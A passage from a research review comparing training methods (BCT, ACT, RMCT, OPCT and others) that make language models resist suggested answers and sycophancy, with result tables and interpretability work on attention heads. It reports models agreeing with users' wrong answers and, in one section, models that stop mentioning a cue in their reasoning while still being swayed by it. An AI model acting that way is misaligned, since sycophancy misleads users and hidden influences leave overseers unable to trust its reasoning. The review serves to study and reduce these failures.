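ACT and BCT worked about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the rate of giving the suggested answer from 14.0% to 10.8%, and ACT's effect was within the margin of error. Some of the remaining cases are probably ordinary mistakes, because the measure does not subtract how often the model picks the same wrong option on the clean prompt. These results show that the training carries over to new questions, but the tests did not include new cue types.

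The source of the target responses also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPT-3.5's old responses instead of its own, it avoided the suggested answer less often than before training, and its ordinary MMLU accuracy fell from 90% to 66%.

AttCT reduced how often models followed suggested answers on MMLU by 91%, averaged over five models. Gautam and colleagues also tested it on a set of questions from Anthropic that measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated views. Agreement fell only from 90% to 84%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The excess above 50% therefore fell by about 16%, for a transfer ratio of about 0.17. This comparison is rough because opinion questions often have no correct answer for the model to stick to.

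### Scoring the model's own responses

BCT collects its target responses once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this leads models to memorize the surface form of the training data. In their method, *on-policy consistency training* (OPCT), the model being trained writes a new response to the cued prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and gives a probability to each token of that response. Token yₜ receives the score

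δₜ = log p(yₜ | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

where p is the current model's probability and p₀ is the frozen copy's. Training lowers the average score, which is a *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the current model's responses depart from what the frozen copy would write. Suppose the current model answers B with probability 0.6 because the user suggested it, and the frozen copy gives B a probability of 0.1. The score is log 6, or about 1.79, so training makes B less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0.

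Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT-style fine-tuning on three open models. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning and 8.1% after OPCT. The models would have made some of those mistakes anyway. After subtracting the rate on clean prompts, cue following fell from 9.7% to 5.5% with fine-tuning and to 2.4% with OPCT, reductions of 43% and 75%.

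In one test question about causes of lung cancer, the user attributed the wrong answer to "a leading expert". The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B mentioned the study that supports the right answer but still gave the expert's answer, while the OPCT model answered correctly. Fine-tuning also reduced general ability more than OPCT did. On three benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data, but only about 7 after OPCT.

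These tests again use new questions but no new types of cue. The test set has 2,000 new questions and 60 cue templates, but the cues in both training and testing are user opinions, tentative suggestions or appeals to authority. In both, the cue always names a wrong option, as it does in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so a model that avoids the named option would also score well.

### Matching answer rates

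*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* includes a second test on new cue types. Its method, *rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT), only tries to make the model give the cued answer equally often with and without the cue. It samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A response to the cued prompt receives

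reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

p is the share of responses to the cued prompt that give the cued answer, and p₀ is the same share for the clean prompt. T is 1 if a particular response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model gives the cued answer in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. A response that gives the cued answer gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Training therefore lowers the rate with the cue. If that rate falls below 5%, the signs reverse, so the model gains nothing by learning to avoid the cued option.

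The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist an argument for a wrong answer, the cue whose effect had barely changed in Chua and colleagues' experiment. They tested the models on five types of cue left out of training: a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, black squares, wrong labels on worked examples and an answer planted in the assistant's voice. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

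Both BCT and RMCT significantly reduced how often the models followed the trained cue, and BCT reduced it more. On Llama, both methods also significantly reduced how often the model followed the held-out cue types, by similar amounts. On GPT-OSS, RMCT significantly reduced the average across held-out types, but BCT did not, mainly because the model became more likely to follow the planted answer. BCT's transfer ratio was therefore positive on Llama and not clearly different from zero on GPT-OSS.

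The planted answer was the only cue that spanned more than one turn of conversation, and it was one of the cues that BCT had weakened least in GPT-3.5. Adding wrong labels as a second trained cue led to broadly similar results for both methods.

Chance makes these effects harder to measure than those in Chua and colleagues' test. The researchers sampled one answer with the cue and one without it, and counted how often the answer switched to the cued option. If a model is guessing and picks that option 20% of the time with or without the cue, it will switch to it by chance on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions. Guessing was probably common, since the original models got only 11 to 13% of the clean questions right.

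Chance switches remain even if training removes all of the cue's influence, so they make proportional reductions look smaller. Chua and colleagues' measure avoids this because it subtracts the overall rate on clean prompts, so switches in both directions cancel out. The researchers attribute BCT's smaller effect to the test questions being much harder than the training questions.

RMCT needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total, so it used much more compute per question.

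### Whether the model mentions the cue

A developer can sometimes tell that a cue influenced a model's answer because the model's reasoning mentions the cue. BCT's target responses come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one. Training on these responses could teach the model to stop mentioning cues without fully removing their influence.

To test this, the rate-matching researchers looked only at questions where the model had switched to the cued answer. In these cases, both Llama and GPT-OSS mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, for the trained cue and on average for the held-out types. Mentions stayed near their original level in a control trained on clean prompts, so further fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop.

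RMCT does not directly penalize mentioning a cue, and it caused no significant drop in mentions for any held-out cue type. After RMCT, GPT-OSS's responses mentioned held-out cues more often on average, but mentioned the trained cue less often. Rewarding only the final answer can still discourage mentions if responses that discuss the cue also tend to follow it.

The drop in mentions of the cue after BCT may partly reflect which questions remain in the comparison. For example, out of 100 questions, a model might switch its answer on 24 because of the cue and on 16 by chance. If it mentions the cue in half of the cue-driven switches and none of the chance ones, it mentions the cue in 12 of 40 switches, or 30%. If training then reduces the cue-driven switches from 24 to 4, the rate falls to 2 of 20, or 10%, even though the model still mentions the cue in half of the switches it causes. This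 can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama, RMCT reduced switching on held-out types about as much as BCT did, but mentions didn't drop similarly.

The researchers also counted text as a mention if it would make no sense without the cue, including vague references that a developer might miss. The loss of useful warnings could therefore be smaller than the drop in mentions. It also depends on how often the model mentioned cues before training. Chua and colleagues checked responses in which GPT-3.5 gave the cued answer. The model mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of them before BCT and in none afterwards. It never mentioned most of the other cues, even before training.

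OPCT could also discourage a model from mentioning the cue, because the frozen copy has not seen the cue and is likely to give a low probability to words that refer to it. In at least one case, though, a model still mentioned the cue after OPCT. A user asked gpt-oss-20b for its "unbiased opinion" on why a wrong answer to a physics question was right. The model noted in its reasoning that the user wanted an argument for that answer, recognized that the answer was wrong, and gave the correct one.

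## Four consistency methods compared on the same data

Each consistency method was developed with its own data, models and tests, so differences in transfer could come from any of these. Gupta and colleagues used BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT to train two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The training cue was a user's suggested answer, which always came before the question and was correct in 239 cases. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

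The test set had 465 new questions, with the trained cue and five held-out cue types that Chua and colleagues had also used. Gupta and colleagues wrote down predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

### Transfer to the held-out types

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that a wrong cue changed to the cued option, averaged over three training runs. The cues appear at various places in the prompt.

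| Model and method | Trained cue | Held-out types | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2 2B* | | | |
| Before training | 49.0 | 54.6 | |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 0.30 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 0.24 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 0.23 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 0.59 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | |
| Before training | 55.5 | 42.1 | |
| BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 0.00 |
| ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 0.39 |
| AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 0.34 |
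| RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 0.60 |

RMCT transferred best on both models, although Gupta and colleagues had predicted that BCT would transfer best on Gemma. On Llama, BCT had no average effect on the held-out types, with a 95% interval from a 4-point fall to a 4-point rise (transfer ratios of about −0.25 to 0.25). Small differences in ranking mean little because each method kept its developers' settings, so the methods also differ in which weights they train and how many updates they make.

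BCT's zero on Llama is an average of opposite changes:

| Held-out cue | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2 2B* | | | | | |
| Planted earlier answer | 79.4 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Irrelevant fact | 25.5 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Worked example with wrong label | 50.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 73.7 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 50.6 |
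| Black squares | 44.0 | 29.2 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 19.6 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | | |
| Planted earlier answer | 75.1 | 58.0 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 25.6 |
| Irrelevant fact | 13.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Worked example with wrong label | 42.6 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 39.0 | 25.3 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 50.9 | 74.3 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Black squares | 28.4 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 |

BCT made both models more likely to follow an argument for a wrong answer, by 9 points on Gemma and 23 on Llama. Excluding that cue, its transfer ratio on Llama would be about 0.40. In GPT-3.5, BCT had weakened the effect of wrong labels more than that of any other held-out cue, but here only RMCT clearly reduced it. The cues BCT weakens in one model are therefore a poor guide to which it will weaken in another.

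### A preference for the letter D

RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly an artefact of the trained model's bias towards D, which it gave as its answer to 54% of the clean questions. A model that always answered D would be right only when D is correct, and on those questions a wrong cue always names another letter. Its cue following would therefore be 0% even if it had learned nothing about cues.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues added a fixed amount to the original model's score for each letter, so that it chose the letters about as often as the RMCT model did on clean prompts. This shift alone lowered held-out cue following on Gemma from about 60% to 49%. RMCT reached 30%, 19 points lower. BCT was 16 points below the original model shifted to match BCT's letter frequencies, so the correction removes most of RMCT's advantage over BCT. (These figures use the first token of each answer and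 differ slightly from those in the first table.) On Llama, RMCT was 19 points below its shifted model, while ACT, the next best, was 7 points below its own.

RMCT's transfer also depends on the setting. Gupta and colleagues repeated its developers' experiment, in which the model reasons before answering and is trained to resist an argument for a wrong answer. At the middle learning rate, switching to the cued answer fell from 65% to 36% for the trained cue, but only from 42% to 38% for held-out cue types, a transfer ratio of about 0.24. The effect on the trained cue was larger in the developers' own logs, where switching fell to about 14%.

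### Cues after the answer options

Gupta and colleagues also put six wordings of the cue at four positions in 400 test questions. This table shows the percentage by which each method reduced wrong-cue following. Negative values mean the model followed the cue more often than before training.

| Model and method | Before the question (trained) | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
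|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2 2B* | | | | |
| BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
| RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | |
| BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

Later cues are stronger even before consistency training. The original Gemma followed 49% of wrong cues placed before the question and 88% of those at the end of the prompt. But this difference in strength does not explain the pattern, because among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them.

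RMCT on Llama is the only clear exception. When the cue comes after the options, RMCT's results on Gemma again depend on the model's preference for D as an answer. Gupta and colleagues recounted these results, treating every wrong answer as cue following and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter. RMCT then removed only 18% of cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, no more than BCT did.

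The position effect also raises the transfer ratios in the first table. About two thirds of the trained-cue test items put the cue somewhere other than its trained position, which makes the reduction for the trained cue smaller. For ACT on Llama, this reduction was 83% with the cue first and 57% overall. Using 83% would lower the transfer ratio from 0.39 to 0.27.

### Why BCT transferred in GPT-3.5 but not in Llama

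The choice of held-out types does not explain the difference between the two BCT results. On the five types that both studies tested, BCT reduced GPT-3.5's average cue following by 40%, close to the 37% that Chua and colleagues found across all eight.

Cue position explains some of it. Chua and colleagues varied where the cue appeared in training. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT's transfer ratio rose from 0 to 0.30 on Llama and from 0.30 to 0.50 on Gemma. On Llama, the training then worked at more positions but less well at the start of the prompt, where the reduction fell from 72% to 38%.

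The rest of the training data probably mattered too. Chua and colleagues mixed in GPT-3.5's own responses to ordinary instructions, while Gupta and colleagues used responses from other models. Control training without cues made GPT-3.5 follow cues less but made Llama follow them more. Llama's rate of following the trained cue rose from 55.5% to 59.2%, and its rate for held-out cue types rose from 42.1% to 54.5%.

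Compared with this control, BCT reduced Llama's following of the trained cue by 41% and of held-out cue types by 23%, a transfer ratio of 0.56. The ratio was 0.52 for Gemma and 0.36 for GPT-3.5. So the cued examples seem to have weakened the effect of held-out cues on Llama, but the rest of the training strengthened it by about as much.

A further BCT run on Gemma fits this account. It left out the instruction data, computed the loss only on the response, and used a learning rate ten times higher. Cue following fell to 4.5% for the trained cue and 19.3% for held-out cue types, a transfer ratio of 0.71. Because Gupta and colleagues made all three changes together and did not repeat the run on Llama, the instruction data may not be the main reason.

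The two studies differed in both model and answer format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Chua and colleagues let GPT-3.5 reason before answering, while in the later study Gemma and Llama had to answer immediately with a letter. Chua and colleagues also used a BCT training set about eight times larger, though they had found that using fewer cued examples made little difference.

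### Correct cues lose influence too

To test whether the fixes were selective, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly on the clean prompt both before and after training, and added a cue naming either the correct option or a different wrong one. With the cue before the options, the original models followed 58 to 66% of correct cues and 56 to 59% of wrong ones. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of cue by about the same amount. Depending on the method, Gemma then followed 6 to 12% of correct cues and 4 to 8% of wrong ones, while Llama followed 5 to 24% of correct cues and 5 to 17% of wrong ones.

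All four losses reward ignoring the cue, and 80% of the training cues were wrong. Even when the cue was right, BCT's target had a different answer from the cue in 60% of cases for Gemma and 48% for Llama.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found a similar loss in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. Using targets built much as in BCT, they trained the models to give their usual answers even when a system prompt said to please the user. Agreement with users who suggested the correct answer fell from 92% to 76% in one model and from 89% to 50% in the other.

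They also tested a version whose target reasoning first acknowledges the pressure. On questions the models could not answer alone, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30% in one model and from 81% to 25% in the other. Agreement with false suggestions fell from 58% to 4% and from 45% to 2%, respectively. On such questions a model has little basis for telling correct suggestions from false ones, so whether it should follow them depends on how often users are right.

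### Changing BCT's targets

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making BCT selective. The first adjusts the target as if the cue were right with probability r. If p₀(a) is the original model's probability for option a on the clean prompt, and there are K options, the target is a random draw with probabilities proportional to

- p₀(a) × r for the cued option
- p₀(a) × (1 − r) ÷ (K − 1) for each other option

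Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the cue names the second. With r = 0.8, the second option becomes the target 84% of the time. This gives the cue far too much weight, since only 20% of the training cues were correct.

The second method uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer when that is right, replaces it with the correct answer when only the cue is right, and drops the question when both are wrong. These are the results on Gemma, as falls in percentage points averaged over all four cue positions:

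| Version of BCT | Fall in following wrong cues | Fall in following correct cues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 38 |
| Targets that trust the cue (r = 0.8) | 19 | 28 |
| Targets from the answer key | 23 | 24 |
| Varied cue positions | 53 | 67 |
| Response only, no instruction data | 57 | 65 |

Gupta and colleagues would have called a fix selective if the second fall were at most half the first, but no version came close. The two new kinds of target mostly weakened the whole fix, and on Llama neither clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues.

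### Further training on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a model again after a fix. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with 125 steps of training on ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the Gemma model trained with BCT followed the trained cue 19% of the time, up from 12%, and the one trained with RMCT followed it 20% of the time, up from 9%. For Llama, the rate rose from 24% to 43% in the ACT model and from 4% to 19% in the RMCT model.

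The original models also came to follow cues more often, with the rate rising from 49% to 59% on Gemma and from 56% to 70% on Llama. After subtracting these increases, no method shows a clear relapse on the trained cue. Transferred gains seem less secure. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT lost all their improvement on held-out types, and the original model's increase accounts for only part of that loss.

Whether the unwanted behaviour returns with further training probably depends on the kind of data. Training Tang and Khanna's models for 100 steps on their own honest answers to related questions hardly brought it back. But ten steps on examples of the behaviour raised its rate from 1% to 65% in one model and from 5% to 83% in the other.

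### Reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time

Making cues right half the time can avoid teaching a model that they are usually wrong. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this using two-option questions with a cue such as "90% of people choose X". Its reinforcement learning method rewards correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong. When the cue is wrong, the method adds a bonus for the correct answer and a penalty for the cued one. When the cue is right, it penalizes a wrong answer but adds no bonus for agreeing with the cue.

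A model that ignores the cue should score the same whether the cue is right or wrong, so the gap between the two accuracies measures the cue's influence. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 432 test questions:

| Cue | Accuracy, correct cue | Accuracy, wrong cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (trained) | 83.8 → 91.9 | 70.1 → 83.3 | 13.7 → 8.6 |
| Expert authority | 82.5 → 87.9 | 73.1 → 75.6 | 9.4 → 12.3 |
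| Irrelevant information | 78.8 → 77.5 | 45.9 → 85.0 | 32.9 → −7.5 |

Accuracy on clean prompts also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so some of the gains come from generally better answers. The trained cue's gap shrank by 37%, while the authority cue's gap grew slightly. The influence of irrelevant information fell sharply and may have reversed. However, the untrained model's accuracies for that cue are identical to three decimal places on the validation and test questions, so one pair may have been copied by mistake.

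The results for Llama 3.2 3B are better evidence of transfer. A wrong majority opinion lowered the model's accuracy by 35 points compared with clean prompts before training, and by 25 points afterwards. The drop from a wrong authority claim shrank from 41 to 26 points, and the drop from irrelevant information from 36 to 25. The effects of the held-out cues thus shrank at least as much as the effect of the trained one, but Wang and colleagues did not report results with correct cues for this model. Like BCT, the method did not remove Qwen3-4B's preference for options in a certain position.

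In a direct comparison on Qwen3-4B, the model learned to oppose the cue when every training cue was wrong. As a result, the share of answers that stayed the same after a correct majority opinion was added fell from 90% to 71%. With balanced cues, the share stayed at 90%. Balanced cues on two-option questions are right half the time and so carry no information. Training on them can teach a model to ignore cues without opposing them, but it cannot teach the model when to trust them.

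### Learning when to change an answer

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on debates about trivia questions. Two small models debated each question, with several alternative replies at every turn. A program scored each reply by whether it gave the correct answer and how many correct answers followed from it. The researchers then used preference training, which makes the better of two replies more likely than the worse one. Some pairs favoured holding firm and others changing an answer.

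The table shows accuracy on debates where another speaker argues for a wrong answer or for the correct one:

| Model and training | Keeps a correct answer | Adopts a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | |
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| *Llama 3.1 70B* | | |
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

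Training only to resist made both models reject most corrections. Balanced training improved resistance without this effect, so it meets the standard that the BCT versions failed. It also helped against "I don't think so. Are you sure?", which had lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at 73%. This challenge is only partly new, since the training debates also contained plain disagreement.

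Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the trained 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the model's probabilities for its current answer and for the proposed one. The model had learned to choose the more plausible answer, which works when it can recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce.

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used prompts that stated how reliable a source was. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to change its answer only when the source's stated reliability was higher than the model's own confidence. Preference training raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, while supervised training on the same target responses lowered it to 50%. BCT is also supervised, which may partly explain why changing its targets failed. But Gupta and colleagues' prompts gave no information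 about the user's reliability.

### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

A model also needs to follow evidence in the prompt while resisting pressure from the user. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, wrote two passages with opposing evidence for each question. They then added a user's opinion, presented as coming from a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate. An NLI model compares each response with the answer the model gave to the same passage without the opinion. The reward has five parts:

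- a reward for not contradicting that earlier answer
- a reward for a response that the earlier answer entails
- when the evidence opposes the user, a reward equal to the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction
- a penalty for hedging or agreeing with the user's opinion
- on mathematics and physics questions, a reward for factual correctness

The last part has the same formula as the second, so it only gives that part more weight on factual questions.

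After this training, five models gave in less often when a user suggested a wrong answer, a form of pressure the training data did not include. The rate fell by about 16 to 17 percentage points in each model, from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, for example. It is unclear how much of this drop is transfer from learning to resist authority, because on factual questions Llama 3.1 kept its position under the trained pressure 97.1% of the time before training and 96.9% after. Mohsin and colleagues also did not compare these results with a control trained without pressure.

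Another test put the pressure in the question itself, as in "My physics teacher said this is a well-established law. Is my teacher correct?" Llama 3.1 became more consistent when the pressure came from an expert or a group. When users described how much effort they had invested in an opinion, the model's answers to opinion questions became slightly less consistent.

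## What remains inside the model after a fix

A model that stops following a cue may no longer register it, or may still register it but give it less weight. Its answers can look the same either way, so researchers have also examined models' internals after a fix, first in NLI and more recently in assistants.

### Training against an adversary

One way to remove a shortcut from a model's internals is to train the model against a second classifier that relies on the shortcut. In NLI, an *encoder* turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the main classifier predicts the label from both representations. An *adversary* is trained to predict the label from the hypothesis's representation alone, which it can do only by using the hypothesis-only shortcut. Training adjusts the encoder so that the main classifier succeeds and the adversary fails.

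*Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt by Belinkov and colleagues (2019) to remove this bias with one adversary. The resulting models did better on other datasets but worse on Hard SNLI. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's representations could relearn almost all of the bias, so it was unclear whether removing the bias had caused the gains on other datasets.

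Stacey and colleagues used up to 20 adversaries at once. With n adversaries and a setting λ that controls their influence, the encoder and main classifier minimize

loss = (1 − λ) × main loss − (λ ÷ n) × sum of the adversaries' losses

while each adversary minimizes its own loss. After training on SNLI, they froze the encoder and trained 20 new hypothesis-only classifiers on its representations. The table gives the accuracy of the best one, in percent. Always guessing the most common label scores 34%.

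| Numbers per representation | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 66 | 58 | 53 | 52 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

With the largest representation, one adversary removed only 4 of the 32 points of accuracy above guessing, and 20 adversaries removed 13. Larger representations have more room to store the same information in a form that a given adversary misses. Some of the remaining accuracy may be unavoidable, because the main classifier needs information about whether the hypothesis contains "no", and that word is also correlated with the label.

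Stacey and colleagues report that their models beat both the single-adversary models and product of experts across 12 other NLI datasets, and that models generalized better when more of the bias had been removed. This is evidence that removing the bias contributed to the gains. But how much bias a classifier can relearn depends partly on the type of classifier, so a low score on this test does not prove that the information is gone.

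### Debiased models that encode more of the shortcut

Product of experts and related methods change what the model predicts, without directly penalizing what it represents. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested whether such methods also make the shortcut harder to detect in the model's representations. Mendelson and Belinkov trained *probes*, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict properties of a sentence pair from a frozen BERT model's representation of it. These properties included whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and whether the hypothesis contains a negative word.

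Probe accuracy can be high even when the property is hard to extract, so they also measured *description length*. The probe predicts the property for one batch of examples at a time, training on each batch before moving to the next. Each prediction costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct value. A property that is easy to read costs few bits in total, because the probe learns it from few examples. They report

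compression = bits needed without the representation ÷ bits needed with it

For a yes-or-no property that holds for half of 1,000 examples, the numerator is 1,000 bits. If the probe needs 250 bits, compression is 4.

These results are averages over five runs for models trained on MultiNLI. HANS accuracy is for pairs where the named rule wrongly predicts entailment.

| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
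|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularization, shallow model | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, very small BERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS, but overlap was also easier to extract from its representations. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the power γ in debiased focal loss increased compression further, meaning overlap became even easier to extract. For nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is plural, compression was about the same as in ordinary NLI models, so the increase was fairly specific to the shortcut.

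Mendelson and Belinkov then correlated gains on challenge sets with compression across methods, for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six of the correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation in MultiNLI, at −0.26, where some models made negation easier to extract without improving on the hard items. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the values are rough. The link also did not hold for two methods on SNLI, which raised HANS accuracy without making overlap easier to extract.

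None of this shows that debiased models rely more on the shortcut. A probe shows that a classifier can predict overlap from the representation, but the model's own final layer might not use it. The model may need to detect overlap to discount it. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping a head's output

*Activation patching* makes such a change. Suppose a model answers C to the question about −8 × (−4), but switches to B after "I think the answer is B". The researcher:

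1. Runs the clean prompt and saves the output of one attention head at the last token, just before the answer.
2. Runs the cued prompt, replacing that head's output at the last token with the saved one.
3. Checks whether the answer returns to C.

If it does, that head was helping to carry the cue's influence to the answer.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues applied this to four cue types: a user's suggestion, a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and a worked example with a wrong label. They ranked heads by how many cue-induced answer changes each one reversed alone, then patched the top eight together on other examples. The eight heads reversed 92% of the changes in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. (In Llama, a fifth of the test examples had also been used to choose the heads.)

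A set of eight could still consist of two heads for each cue. They therefore chose heads using only three cue types and tested them on the fourth, with 32 to 40 answer changes per test:

| Cue left out when choosing heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 90% | 75% |
| Planted earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Worked example with wrong label | 93% | 69% |

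Random heads averaged 1 to 6%. This is good evidence that the four cues share a route in these two models. But the route has spare capacity, since in four of five models, disabling the most important single head reduced cue following by at most one point more than disabling a random head did.

The pattern was weaker in Qwen 2.5 14B, where patching the top eight heads reversed 44% of the changes and patching the top sixteen reversed 58%. It was weaker still on open trivia questions with no answer options. On those questions, patching reversed 16% of the changes in Gemma 2 2B, compared with at most 7% for random heads. In Llama it reversed 7%, barely more than random heads did. Part of the shared route may handle option letters, in which case multiple-choice tests would overstate how much different cues have in common.

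The heads do play some part when a user challenges an answer in a later turn. Patching them reversed 75% of the resulting retractions in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

Training can also strengthen the effects of several cues at once without targeting any of them. Gupta and colleagues compared public versions of four Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models from before and after their final reinforcement learning stage. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue type, the cue raised the probability of the cued option more after this stage than before it.

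In one model from each family, they then swapped the two versions' attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first head that attends to the cued letter. For suggested answers, the swap moved the cue's effect in each version 61 to 73% of the way to its level in the other. For arguments and black squares, which they had kept out of the earlier analysis, it moved the effect 48 to 78% of the way in the three cases where the versions differed measurably. A change in these layers can therefore alter the effects of quite different cues.

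Correct and wrong suggestions appear to affect the model by the same route. When the researchers reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its usual weight, they removed 75% of the extra errors that wrong suggestions caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

### The same heads after consistency training

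Gupta and colleagues compared the four consistency methods and tested whether training had disabled this route. They patched seven heads in Gemma 2 2B and three in Llama 3.1 8B, all chosen before training, and counted how many of the remaining cue-induced errors this corrected.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 84% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
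| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 60% | 68% | 69% | 81% |

Random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12% of the errors. The errors that survive training therefore still depend mainly on the same heads. Most of these errors involve held-out cues, whose influence training had reduced less. But the test covers only failures, so it can't show how training fixed the other answers.

To locate the fix, the researchers used a *layer swap*. They copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the fix each block reproduced. They could not test RMCT this way because it also changes other kinds of weights.

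| Model and method | Early layers | Layers just before the heads | Layers with the heads | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2 2B* | | | | |
| BCT | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
| ACT | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| AttCT | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | |
| BCT | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| ACT | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
| AttCT | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because either of two blocks may be enough to fix the same answer. In every row, the two blocks before the heads reproduce the largest share of the fix, though for BCT on Llama the later layers also reproduce a quarter of it. The Llama results come from one training run per method.

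For the trained cue, ACT and AttCT may work partly by reducing what reaches the heads that normally attend to the cued letter. In Gemma, these heads attended to the cue about 20% less on questions the training fixed, but only 1 or 2% less on questions where the model still followed the cue. When the researchers pooled all six cue types, however, attention fell about equally on fixed and unfixed questions, so reduced attention in these heads doesn't explain which held-out cues the model learned to resist.

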